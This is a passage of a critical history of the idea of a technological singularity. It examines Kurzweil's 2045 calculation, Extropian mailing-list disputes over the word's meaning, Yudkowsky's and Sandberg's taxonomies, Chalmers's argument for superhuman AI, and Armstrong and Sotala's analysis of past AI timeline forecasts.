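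In Kurzweil's account, the three revolutions depend on each other. Billions of nanobots in the brain's capillaries would scan it in detail, which would help engineers reproduce its methods in AI. The nanobots would also connect brains to computers, so the growing intelligence would be partly ours. He used the same reasoning against people who feared that longer lives would cause overpopulation. He thought they were ignoring other changes that would come with longer lives, since nanotechnology would also produce enough for everyone. This is a fair objection to many forecasts, but it also makes his own more fragile, because the worry about resources returns if life extension arrives without nanotechnology.

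### How fast is "so rapid"?

Unlike some of his predecessors, Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite, but would become so extreme that the curve would look almost vertical to unenhanced people. He placed his own time near the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no knee, because where it appears to bend depends on how the graph is scaled. If something doubles every year, its graph for the next ten years has the same shape as its graph for the last ten, once the vertical axis is rescaled.

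He measured general progress by the rate of "paradigm shift", or fundamental technical change, a rate he thought was doubling every decade. From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate reached by its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress in a way that covers printing, vaccines and the World Wide Web.

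Kurzweil's evidence for the acceleration was a graph of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The gaps between milestones shrink steadily towards the present, and he found the same pattern when he combined fifteen different lists. This agreement shows that he did not pick the events to suit his argument, but all the lists may share a bias, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A historian in 1900 could have drawn a similar graph, with railways, telegraphs and telephones crowded at the end. The surviving copy of the Extropian FAQ raises the possibility of the same bias in a similar curve.

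Kurzweil applied his method to drug development at a conference in 2003. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had predicted there that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that this would take five to ten years, since blocking a single gene had already done it in mice. No such drug existed by 2013, and the weight-loss drugs that later became popular work largely by reducing appetite.

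### The arithmetic behind 2045

The date of 2045 does not come from the paradigm-shift rate or from the three revolutions. In AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, researchers reconstructed the calculation from several pages of the book. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy at least 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000.
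3. So each year's new computers will perform at least 10^17 × 10^9 = 10^26 calculations per second.
4. All living human brains together also perform about 10^26. This is ten billion people at 10^16 each.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, so each year's new computers will perform 10^35, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil thought that matching humanity's total in the early 2030s would not be profound enough to count as the singularity, but that exceeding it a billion times would be. AI Impacts found it unclear why the earlier events would not also transform society. A billion times might make sense as an upper bound, because something disruptive should surely have happened by then, but that is not a reason to expect the singularity at that level.

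The last step, a billionfold gain in computing per dollar between the early 2030s and 2045, would also require a doubling about every five and a half months. Kurzweil wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, and that this gives a factor of a billion in thirty years. At that rate, the gain would take until the early 2060s. He expected the doubling time to shorten because success attracts more investment, but the 2045 date depends heavily on this shortening, which is harder to support than steady doubling.

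The following table supposes that new computers match all human brains in 2031 and that annual spending then stays constant.

| New computing each year, relative to all human brains | Year if it doubles every 5.6 months | Year if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2031 | 2031 |
| A thousand times | 2036 | 2041 |
| A million times | 2040 | 2051 |
| A billion times | 2045 | 2061 |

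The choice of threshold therefore moves the date by fourteen to thirty years, and nothing in Kurzweil's definition favours one row over another.

AI Impacts noted some smaller gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compared one year's production of computers with all existing brains, when he should have compared all the computers in use. This probably makes little difference if computers last only a few years. A larger problem is that he didn't show when the software would be ready. He argued that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, and he pointed to models of a couple of dozen of its several hundred regions. But he never showed that this knowledge would be sufficient by a particular year, and even exponential growth could be too slow if it started far enough from the goal.

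Like the Extropians, Kurzweil defined the singularity broadly but dated it by computing alone. Nanotechnology and biotechnology hardly appear in his calculation. Nanotechnology might supply the faster circuits, but any other way of making them would give the same date. If computers reached 10^35 on schedule but medicine and manufacturing changed little, his definition might not be met, even though his arithmetic was correct.

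He kept the date but changed his description of the event. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that people will merge with their AI by 2045 and in effect become "a billion fold" more intelligent. The publisher's description of a later book still expects the singularity by 2045, but describes it as connecting our brains to AI and enhancing our intelligence "a millionfold". The second figure is a thousand times smaller, and it refers to an increase in our own intelligence rather than the output of the world's computer factories.

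### Convergence without a singularity

The idea that technologies would reinforce each other also appeared in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a report edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge and sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. It predicted that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would combine, partly because all four could draw on a common understanding of matter at very small scales. The aim was to make people healthier and more capable. This did not require runaway progress or an unpredictable future, so someone could accept the whole programme and still reject the singularity.

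Bainbridge later surveyed 26 technologists about when various applications of these fields would arrive. They gave a median date of 2085 for having the computing power and scientific knowledge to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. This is a weaker condition than having built such a machine, and the question did not mention superhuman ability. Kurzweil expected both the means and the machine before 2030. The sample is too small to say much about expert opinion, but the answers show that people could believe in converging technologies without accepting Kurzweil's dates.

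### The quarrel on the Extropians list

In 2001 members of the Extropians' mailing list began to argue about what "singularity" had originally meant. They had recently been exposed to Kurzweil's ideas. Molloy (2001) had posted a summary of *The Singularity Is Near* to the list in February, and Kurzweil had given the keynote talk at the Extropians' conference in June. On 30 July Harvey Newstrom asked whether anyone else remembered "an earlier, more generic meaning" of the word, or whether he was having false memories.

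Sandberg (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, joked in reply that Newstrom must have come from a parallel universe where Vinge was mainly interested in intelligence amplification and allowed other routes to the singularity, whereas in this universe everyone discussed wildly evolving AI. Vinge had in fact thought intelligence amplification was the easier route.

Yudkowsky (2001), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered in the same thread by reposting a letter he had published in a programming magazine in March 2000. He argued that the word "singularity" had come almost full circle. It first meant a mathematical function going to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, and then, with Vinge, a breakdown in our ability to understand the future. People then began to look for graphs that went to infinity. He mentioned forecasts of when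 engineers would work with single atoms, when lifespans would grow by more than a year per year, and when world population would become infinite if it followed a certain curve. The last forecast, for 2029, had nothing to do with intelligence. He concluded that the word "really means" the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of our predictions.

The argument returned in March 2002, when a member called John B wrote that our grasp of technology decreases as technology increases. He thought the singularity would approach in this way, and that people might keep falling further behind until they could no longer adapt. Yudkowsky (2002) replied that the singularity "*is* IA and AI, by definition", where IA stands for intelligence amplification, and called the version based on acceleration "a noncanonical mutant spinoff meme".

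Yudkowsky was right about Vinge, who had made superhuman minds the essence of the singularity in 1993. In September 2005, Vinge still described the essential development as creativity and intellect that surpass those of present-day humans. But Yudkowsky was wrong that Vinge was the first to apply the word to the future. Ulam had used it in 1958 for accelerating progress, without mentioning superhuman minds, so there was an earlier and more generic meaning, whether or not it was the one Newstrom remembered.

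The history of a word can't settle how people should use it now. The better argument for Yudkowsky's side is that if "singularity" covers superhuman minds, rapid change and any curve that rises steeply, people will take evidence for one as evidence for the others. Population graphs, for example, are not evidence of when a machine will design a better machine. The argument for the broader meaning is that ordinary people would care about being unable to adapt, whatever the cause.

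In September 2001 Waldemar Ingdahl asked on the list whether the singularity was a relic of Christian ideas about the end of time. Sandberg denied that the idea of the singularity came from the "omega point" of the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin, which was an endpoint of history with no link to acceleration. But he complained that people who discussed the singularity often ended up sounding like theologians, and compared the subject to "sticky fly paper". He thought they wasted energy "debating nanomachines on a pin" when they should be working out how to reach the singularity.

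The dispute matters if the technologies arrive separately, as in a world with superhuman AI but no assemblers, or one with assemblers but no mind above the human level.

| Definition | Superhuman AI, no assemblers | Assemblers, no superhuman mind |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | No |
| John B | Only if people can no longer adapt | Only if people can no longer adapt |
| Sandberg's glossary | Yes, if development accelerates beyond what we can conceive | Perhaps, on the same condition |
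| Extropian FAQ | Undecided until progress slows | Undecided until progress slows |
| Kurzweil | Only when unenhanced people cannot follow technical progress | No, because machines are not redesigning themselves |

### If computing races ahead and nanotechnology stalls

A forecaster who has predicted "the singularity" in the broad sense should score each of its component predictions separately rather than wait for these definitions to agree. Suppose she gives superhuman AI a 60% chance by 2045, assemblers a 20% chance and both together a 15% chance. Her probability for the singularity is then 15% if it requires both and 65% if either is enough, so a reader who sees only one number for "singularity" can't tell which she means.

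Suppose that by 2035 AI has advanced quickly but assemblers are no closer. Her AI forecast has done well, and she should say plainly that her nanotechnology forecast has done badly. She should not treat the success of AI as partly confirming her forecast for assemblers, or the failure of assemblers as evidence that AI is less capable than it seems. She should also revise forecasts that depended on assemblers, giving later dates for nanobots that scan the brain. She need not delay her forecasts of AI software if programmers have managed without the scans.

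The stall might end if superhuman AI turns out to be very good at designing molecular machines, as Drexler hoped. She might therefore reasonably keep a fairly high probability of assemblers soon after superhuman AI. But this is a new forecast based on the AI's abilities, and it does not support the old forecast that the technologies would advance together.

The order of arrival also affects who becomes more intelligent. Kurzweil expected no clear distinction between human and machine after the singularity, because nanobots would connect our brains to computers. Without nanobots or some other close connection, machines would rapidly become more intelligent while people remained roughly as they are. That future would be much closer to the one Good and Vinge described, even if it arrived in the year Kurzweil predicted.

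## Attempts to separate the meanings of singularity, 1996 to 2010

The Extropians argued over whether "singularity" meant superhuman minds or rapid change. In mathematics the word often describes a quantity that becomes infinite, and a few writers applied that meaning to technology. Almost nobody seriously expected infinite technology, but the literal reading shows how much a forecast can depend on one assumption about feedback.

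### Infinite computing power in four years

In November 1996 Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians' list that computing power would go to infinity four years after computers matched human researchers. He started from the rule that computing power doubles every two years. He reasoned that once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the computers experience them.

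The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers, who run on the new computers, now think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. The total time in years is S = 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... The terms after the first add up to half of S, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4 and means that an infinite number of doublings fits into four years.

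The schedule becomes absurd well before the end. After twenty doublings, computers are about a million times as fast as at the start, and two minutes of the four years remain. The researchers then have one minute to design, build and install the next generation.

The sum is correct, but it describes real computers only under some strong assumptions:

- A computer as powerful as a brain can do research as well as a person. Robin Hanson replied on the list that computer power does not equal smartness.
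- Computer power would otherwise have kept doubling. Eugene Leitl, another member, denied this and wrote that computers were already in "the saturation zone", with memory bandwidth hardly rising.
- Every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one takes 50% more than the last, the total is eight years. If each takes twice as much, every doubling lasts two years and nothing speeds up.
- Only thinking takes time. If building and testing each new computer adds a fixed three months, twenty doublings take nine years, and power never doubles more often than every three months.
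- No physical limit stops the process.

Later that month, Yudkowsky (1996) posted a letter titled *Nanotechnology*. He used a doubling time of eighteen months, which shortens the final phase to three years, and put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and current computers at 10^12. Closing that gap takes 16.6 doublings, or about twenty-five years, so computers would match the brain in late 2021 and become infinitely powerful about three years later. He gave the date as "approximately 2025". Further down the letter, he called these arguments "totally implausible". He considered them too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, however fast it doubles, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

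Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had published a more careful version in 1985, which Sandberg describes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). In the model, money buys machine researchers that join a fixed number of human ones, and computing power per dollar doubles faster as this community grows. If the doubling time starts at four years, the model reaches infinity in under five years with generous funding. With a hundredth of the money it takes about twenty-one years, which is less than five times as long. Like Bostrom later, Solomonoff expected people to copy trained machines instead of training each one.

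Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ* stated the literal reading most bluntly. Worley told singularitarians, transhumanists who worked to bring the singularity about, that it was "the time when technology progresses infinitely fast". He imagined an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next one in half the time. He then added that the singularity was "not quite so simple" and called it a turning point in the history of the universe and something like a horizon, so a newcomer would have met at least three definitions within a few paragraphs.

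Worley also reported that most Singularitarians agreed that if the singularity had not occurred by 2030, it would probably be because a disaster had prevented it. They did not seem to consider that the world might reach 2031 with neither a singularity nor a disaster.

### Exponential growth and growth that blows up

A simple equation shows when growth reaches infinity:

X' = gX^φ

Here X is the amount of knowledge or technology, X' is how fast it grows, g is a constant, and φ (phi) sets how strongly existing knowledge helps people to find more. If φ is 1, doubling the knowledge doubles the speed of discovery. X then grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals but never becoming infinite. If φ is greater than 1, doubling the knowledge more than doubles the speed of discovery, and X reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

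Suppose that X starts at 1, g is 0.05 per year and φ is 2. The solution is X = 1/(1 − 0.05t), where t is the number of years. X reaches 2 after ten years, 4 after fifteen and 20 after nineteen. It reaches 200 about five weeks before the end of the twentieth year, and the formula divides by zero at twenty years. The doubling times are ten years, five years, two and a half years and so on, which is Yudkowsky's pattern with a slower start. If φ is 1 instead, X is only about 2.7 after twenty years.

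The date is very sensitive to φ. If φ is 1.1, X becomes infinite only after 200 years, and if φ is exactly 1, it never does. Nobody can measure the growth of all human knowledge accurately enough to distinguish these cases.

Moravec explored equations in which the difference is even harder to see. In one, knowledge X grows at the rate (1 + log X)X, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. In another, it grows at the rate (1 + log²X)X and reaches infinity in a finite time. If both start at 1, the second is still behind after one unit of time, at about 4.7 compared with 5.6. It becomes infinite at about 1.57 units, when the first has reached about 45.

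In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out such growth because he thought infinite information unlikely. His own model stays finite because it assumes that computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate, regardless of knowledge. Sandberg points out that if knowledge increased those resources at all, this model would also grow to infinity. Better technology probably does enlarge the economy that pays for computers, so Kurzweil avoided infinity only by leaving this effect out.

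Some economists reject any model that reaches infinity. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from nothing at a finite date in the past. Only φ = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg thinks these conditions are too strict, because a model can fit the present and near future without holding for all time. Newton's law of gravity, for example, predicts the orbits of planets very well even though it stops applying at zero distance, where it gives an infinite force between two points.

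In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, the date given in their paper's title. The curve had fitted the past fairly well, but population has grown more slowly than it predicts since about 1970, so the change of regime came more than half a century before that date. When a growth model reaches infinity in a given year, we should conclude that something it omits will take over by then, and perhaps much sooner.

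In a model of cities by Luis Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues, larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, so growth heads for infinity. The researchers expected resources to run short first, after which the city would shrink and collapse unless a major innovation restarted growth. Each such innovation would have to come sooner than the one before. A forecaster who has only the rising curve therefore can't tell whether it will end in a slowdown, a collapse or a new kind of growth.

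### Hanson's discussion of Vinge

Hanson wanted the singularity examined more critically than casual conversation allowed. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to write about Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and anyone could then join a two-week debate on the Extropians' list.

Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He agreed that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its suggestion of infinity. He quite liked "the transcendence" as a replacement, apart from its religious associations.

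Bostrom, one of the thirteen, asked whether the singularity would have happened if superhuman minds appeared and progress became almost vertical, but people could still predict a good deal about the result. In his reply, Vinge treated very fast progress as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence, which removed speed from the definition. He kept reduced understanding in it, so Bostrom's case remained hard to classify.

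Most of the criticism concerned that loss of understanding. Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, whereas a creature with human-level cognition could understand a higher mind at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He also described a superhuman mind that people might find fairly easy to imagine. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because a vast unconscious part would supply it with answers.

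Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, questioned the animal comparison. His argument, which opens the debate collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), is that insects do predict people in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies treat us as large animals and keep away, which is often wise, and lice and cockroaches have long thrived among people. We might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts.

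This is a good reply to the claim that nothing would be predictable, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Insects have successful habits because, over many generations, those with worse habits died. People would meet posthumans without any such history. A cockroach's habits fail against an insecticide that its ancestors never encountered.

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many clever people, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used it to shut down analysis. Vinge did not quite do so, but he wrote that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself. He added that such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the transition were slow.

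Hanson accepted the description "qualitatively less understandable" but questioned Vinge's timing. He observed that most thoughtful people would expect our descendants to become hard to imagine over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson took Vinge's reason to be that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster. But progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years in which human brains ran no faster, and over the last century processors had become far faster without much increase in economic growth.

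Finney answered that computers might still be too weak to make much difference, but that they would dominate the world's total brainpower within a few decades. Hanson replied that even if total computing power set the pace of growth and kept growing at its then-current rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would be extremely fast by historical standards but would not transform the world in a month or two.

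Hanson also returned to the halving-time argument, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth. He objected that if all human thought drives the improvement of computers, the threefold rise in population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time, and it had not. If only the work of computer researchers counts, he argued, doubling their number next year should halve the doubling time, which nobody would expect. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was not plausible and said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. Damien Sullivan expected engineers to keep using each generation of chips to design the next, but saw no reason why growth should become explosive rather than exponential.

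By 16 September Hanson had given up on using Vinge to focus the debate. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about speed. Yudkowsky had resisted the whole approach. He considered Vinge "the person who noticed it", not the person who invented it, and thought the debate should be about the real event in the Earth's future. This makes the term very difficult to define, because people who each think it names something already on its way will see any different definition as a factual mistake rather than another choice of meaning.

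### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) divided ideas about the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School and its advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil, Smart) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Change follows smooth curves, so we can date new technologies fairly precisely |
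| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future without being equally smart |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The feedback runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

The core claims support each other, and a person could easily believe that technology accelerates, that it will produce smarter minds, and that those minds will improve themselves. But the strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the event horizon claim that the future after that point can't be predicted. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because it assumes that computers will improve at the old pace after far faster minds take over the research. The intelligence explosion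 claim conflicts with the event horizon claim too, because expecting minds to surge to superintelligence is a prediction about what happens after they surpass ours.

Yudkowsky illustrated the strong event horizon with chess, where predicting Deep Blue's moves requires playing as well as Deep Blue. But a mediocre player can still predict with great confidence that Deep Blue will beat him. Similarly, if we know a superhuman mind's goal, we might foresee the result without knowing how the mind will achieve it. The strong claim therefore also requires that we can't predict the mind's goals, and the chess example doesn't support that.

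He compared the strong intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. It keeps growing when each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to only ten in total, including itself, before the process dies out. This condition is clearer than Good's, but it does not imply reaching infinity in a finite time, which would also require the rounds to get shorter.

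Yudkowsky called the event horizon the original meaning of the term, although Vinge had put superhuman minds first. Yudkowsky dismissed the Extropian FAQ's definition, the moment when progress is fastest, because he thought nothing followed from it. Asking what follows from a definition is a useful test, because a forecaster who predicts a date for a singularity should be able to say what will be different afterwards.

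### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature and named typical proponents of each. Several of the meanings came from outside the transhumanist debate. Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen, for instance, wrote about how smaller systems combine under a new level of control, as single cells did when they formed animals. The third column of the table lists suggested evidence that would show each event had occurred.

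| Meaning | Proponents | Evidence that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil, Smart | Technology and output grow at least exponentially for a long period |
| Self-improving technology | Gary Flake | New tools measurably shorten the development of the next ones |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Successive minds design smarter successors, with gains that do not die away |
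| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | One mind far outperforms the best people in practically every field |
| Prediction horizon | Vinge | Forecasters who used to beat simple guesses no longer do |
| Phase transition | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | A new form of organisation takes over from individual humans |
| Complexity disaster | Didier Sornette, West | Growth brings more frequent crises, then breaks down |
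| Inflexion point | Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis | Progress peaks and then slows for a long time |
| Infinite progress | Few, if any | None is possible, because every measurement is finite |

Some of these events have arguably happened already. Technology has grown exponentially in many fields for decades, and Sullivan's chip designers had a self-improving technology in the 1990s. David LePoire fitted the history of physics to an S-shaped curve with its midpoint in 1925, which would put the inflexion point for physics long in the past. Hanson divided the growth of the human economy into eras of hunting, farming and industry, in which it doubled about every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. If each shift to a faster era counts as a phase transition, there have already been two, and Hanson proposed that another might come this century.

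Sandberg added that a singularity might be local, when one entity or small group takes off, or global, when the whole economy does. It might also happen on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Nine meanings, two extents and four timescales give 72 combinations. Not all of them make sense, but two people who agree that "the singularity" will come in 2040 could still be expecting different things.

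The taxonomy also limits what counts as evidence for each meaning. Long records of growth bear on accelerating change, which is supposed to be under way already. They are nearly useless as evidence for the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon, which depend on minds that do not exist yet. Even on acceleration, the records are ambiguous. Modis collected turning points in the history of evolution and fitted them to an S-curve, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil plotted the same data as evidence that his rate of paradigm shift was doubling. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the data could support both readings. Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep equation", an even bolder forecast based on five data points, predicts infinitely many revolutions in human thought before about 2053.

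Sandberg found few models of an intelligence explosion, although he thought such an explosion might matter most. The models he surveyed could describe the growth of knowledge or of an economy with a few variables, but nobody could quantify how hard it is to design a better mind, and Good's argument also lacks this quantity.

### Chalmers and the critics

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, avoided that problem by setting out an argument about intelligence without specifying a growth curve. In his 2010 paper he argued roughly as follows:

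1. There will be AI of human level.
2. If there is AI of human level, there will be AI that surpasses it.
3. If there is AI that surpasses human level, there will be AI that surpasses it by a great deal.

Chalmers concluded that there will be vastly superhuman AI. He attached an exception to each premise of his argument for obstacles such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

According to the singularity entry on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, he supported the first premise in two ways. Evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers might too, and they might also do it by copying a brain in software. The second premise depends on an "extensibility method", a method of making intelligent machines that people or machines can improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Copying a brain might not be such a method, because engineers could reproduce every neuron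 accurately without knowing how to make the result more intelligent, though they could probably run it faster. The third premise applies the same reasoning repeatedly.

The argument doesn't mention acceleration, infinity or unpredictability, so objections to those ideas don't affect it. Its separate premises also make it easier to see where critics disagree. Penrose's view that machines cannot match human mathematicians counts against the first premise. The philosopher Max More told Vinge in 1998 that human-level AI was fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote, which amounts to doubting the second. Hanson suspected that early improvements to a mind would be easy and later ones progressively harder, which would count against the third. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the conclusion about a 51% chance.

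Others soon dropped the word's wider associations. Muehlhauser (2012) cited Sandberg's survey as a reason to begin by explaining what he was not claiming. He then considered separate claims about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2100, whether an intelligence explosion would probably follow, and whether it would be good or disastrous, so a reader could accept any one of them and doubt the others.

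The computer scientist Nick Szabo thought the concept of a singularity was incoherent under any definition he knew. He accepted that computers help to improve computers and that growth might be very fast for a time. But he argued that information processing depends on the number of particles within reach, which can grow at most with the cube of time because nothing travels faster than light. Every exponential curve must therefore eventually flatten into an S-shape. He also did not see what was special about a future we cannot predict, since nobody can forecast share prices or much of the weather, and forecasters generally have a poor record.

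The first objection is right that growth can't be infinite, but it gives little indication of when growth would level off. Sandberg gives a physical limit of about 10^43 bits for a system a metre across that weighs a kilogram. A one-terabyte disk of that weight holds about 10^13 bits, so storage could double about a hundred times before reaching that limit. At eighteen months per doubling, that would take 150 years. Practical limits would surely come sooner, but physics alone allows more than enough growth for every other meaning in Sandberg's list.

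Szabo's point about prediction is stronger, because defenders of the event horizon must then say what kind of ignorance they mean. We do not know next July's temperature in Paris, but we know that it will not be minus forty. Beyond a true prediction horizon, we could not give even such a range. We might be unable to say whether there would be any people, or whether the economy would double in a year or in a week. Such ignorance would be unusual, and forecasters could at least check for it by recording how often outcomes fall outside their ranges.

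### A history of steady growth

Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2035 and never improves. The machines can do any intellectual job as well as a competent person, but they are no better than the best people and think no faster. World output grows at 4% a year for the next two centuries, doubling about every eighteen years, and ends up roughly 2,500 times as large.

The machines in this history must also stay expensive. In Hanson's economic model, cheap machine workers make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does now, because factories can build them on demand, much faster than people grow up. If each machine always costs about as much as the person it replaces, owners have little reason to build huge numbers of them, and steady growth is at least conceivable.

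This history satisfies Sandberg's first meaning, accelerating change, because exponential growth is enough. It also fits Yudkowsky's strong version, since the curve is smooth and someone could have extended it accurately from 2035. Kurzweil's requirement that technological change be extremely rapid and deep is harder to judge. Output grows no faster than in some past decades, yet the people of 2235 might find 2035 unbearably poor.

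Whether the history counts as self-improving technology depends on how the phrase is read. Better tools help to produce better tools, which may be all the phrase requires, but each doubling takes as long as the last. The history contains no intelligence explosion, superintelligence or complexity disaster. It has no inflexion point while growth remains steady, and no infinite progress, because an exponential curve never becomes infinite. Machines doing half the world's office work may count as a phase transition, depending on whether they take over decisions or only carry them out.

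It is also unclear whether this world has a prediction horizon, because economists can forecast total output a century ahead but probably cannot say what people will spend it on. Chalmers's first premise would have come true, but his second would have failed. Vinge would have said that the singularity had not happened, because there were still no minds on Earth cleverer than people's.

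## What happened when the loose forecasts were collected, 2012 to 2016

Sandberg and Yudkowsky had sorted out the meanings of "singularity" but had not checked how well people predict human-level AI. The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950, and they found 257. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used this collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* to ask whether such predictions are reliable.

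Of the 257 forecasts, 95 "could be construed" as giving a date for human-level AI. Some of the others were arguments such as "computers can't think because they don't have bodies". Armstrong's first write-up, *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?*, calls "construed" the operative word, since very few forecasters had named a year and attached a 50% chance to it.

### One date for every statement

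To compare the 95 statements, Armstrong turned each into a single "median" date for human-level AI. Armstrong published his rules with the data and encouraged other people to produce their own dates:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source reported the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
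- If the forecast was for partial AI or superintelligent AI, and the forecaster gave no other date, he used that date unchanged.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" might describe a range or only a deadline, so dating them required judgement. Vinge used this phrase in 1993, which could give either 2008, the middle of the range, or 2023, the deadline. The rule about experts means that a survey counts as one forecast, so the sixty-odd computer scientists in the Michie survey of 1972 would together have no more weight than one journalist.

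The last rule does the most to merge different milestones. Armstrong defended it by pointing out that the list had about as many forecasts of subhuman AI as of superhuman AI, and not many of either. That is a reasonable defence of the average, since dates that are too early and too late should roughly cancel out, but mixing milestones still widens the spread. If three forecasters all expect child-like AI in 2020, human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2050, and each publishes a date for a different one of these, the average is 2035, but they seem to disagree by thirty years even though they agree completely. Armstrong and Sotala used the wide spread of dates as evidence that experts contradict each other, and mixing milestones weakens that evidence, though only to the extent that forecasts of subhuman and superhuman AI were common.

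Armstrong and Sotala's paper mentions several forecasts that show how much the wording varied. The table gives the dates the rules would assign to them.

| Forecast | Date | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 2000 | A machine fools an average interrogator 30% of the time in five minutes |
| J. Storrs Hall, 2011 | 2016 or 2021 | AIs replace scientists and other thinking professions |
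| Kurzweil | 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2007 | 2040 | History reaches an "Omega point" |

The four forecasts are compatible, although their dates are up to forty years apart. If a program had fooled enough interrogators in 1999, the single date would make Turing's forecast look like a successful prediction of human-level AI, even if the program could only chat. Hall's forecast is about employment, so it could fail because employers preferred human scientists. Armstrong and Sotala warned that Schmidhuber's paper must be read carefully to work out what counts as an Omega point.

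They thought Kurzweil's forecast needed no interpretation, but it left most of the Turing test undefined. It didn't give the length of the conversation or the skill of the judges, and Turing himself had used two different pass marks.

### Always about twenty years away

The forecast dates were often fifty years apart, and seven were after 2100. One of the seven was Armstrong's own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by. Excluding those seven, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, put the standard deviation at 26 years.

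Over a third of the forecasts placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Armstrong and Sotala counted 21 of 62 expert forecasts and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts in this range. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A popular explanation is that a date twenty years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to check the forecast during the forecaster's career.

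They found no support for the rival Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 forecasts put its arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The cluster is weaker evidence than it looks that forecasters habitually say "twenty years". If everyone writing between 2005 and 2012 sincerely expected AI in 2030, their forecasts would all be 18 to 25 years ahead. Only forecasts made at widely separated times could reveal the habit, and most of these were made within twenty years of one another. One reader of the first write-up redrew its chart with lines for calendar years and thought it showed several groups, the earliest expecting robots by about 2000.

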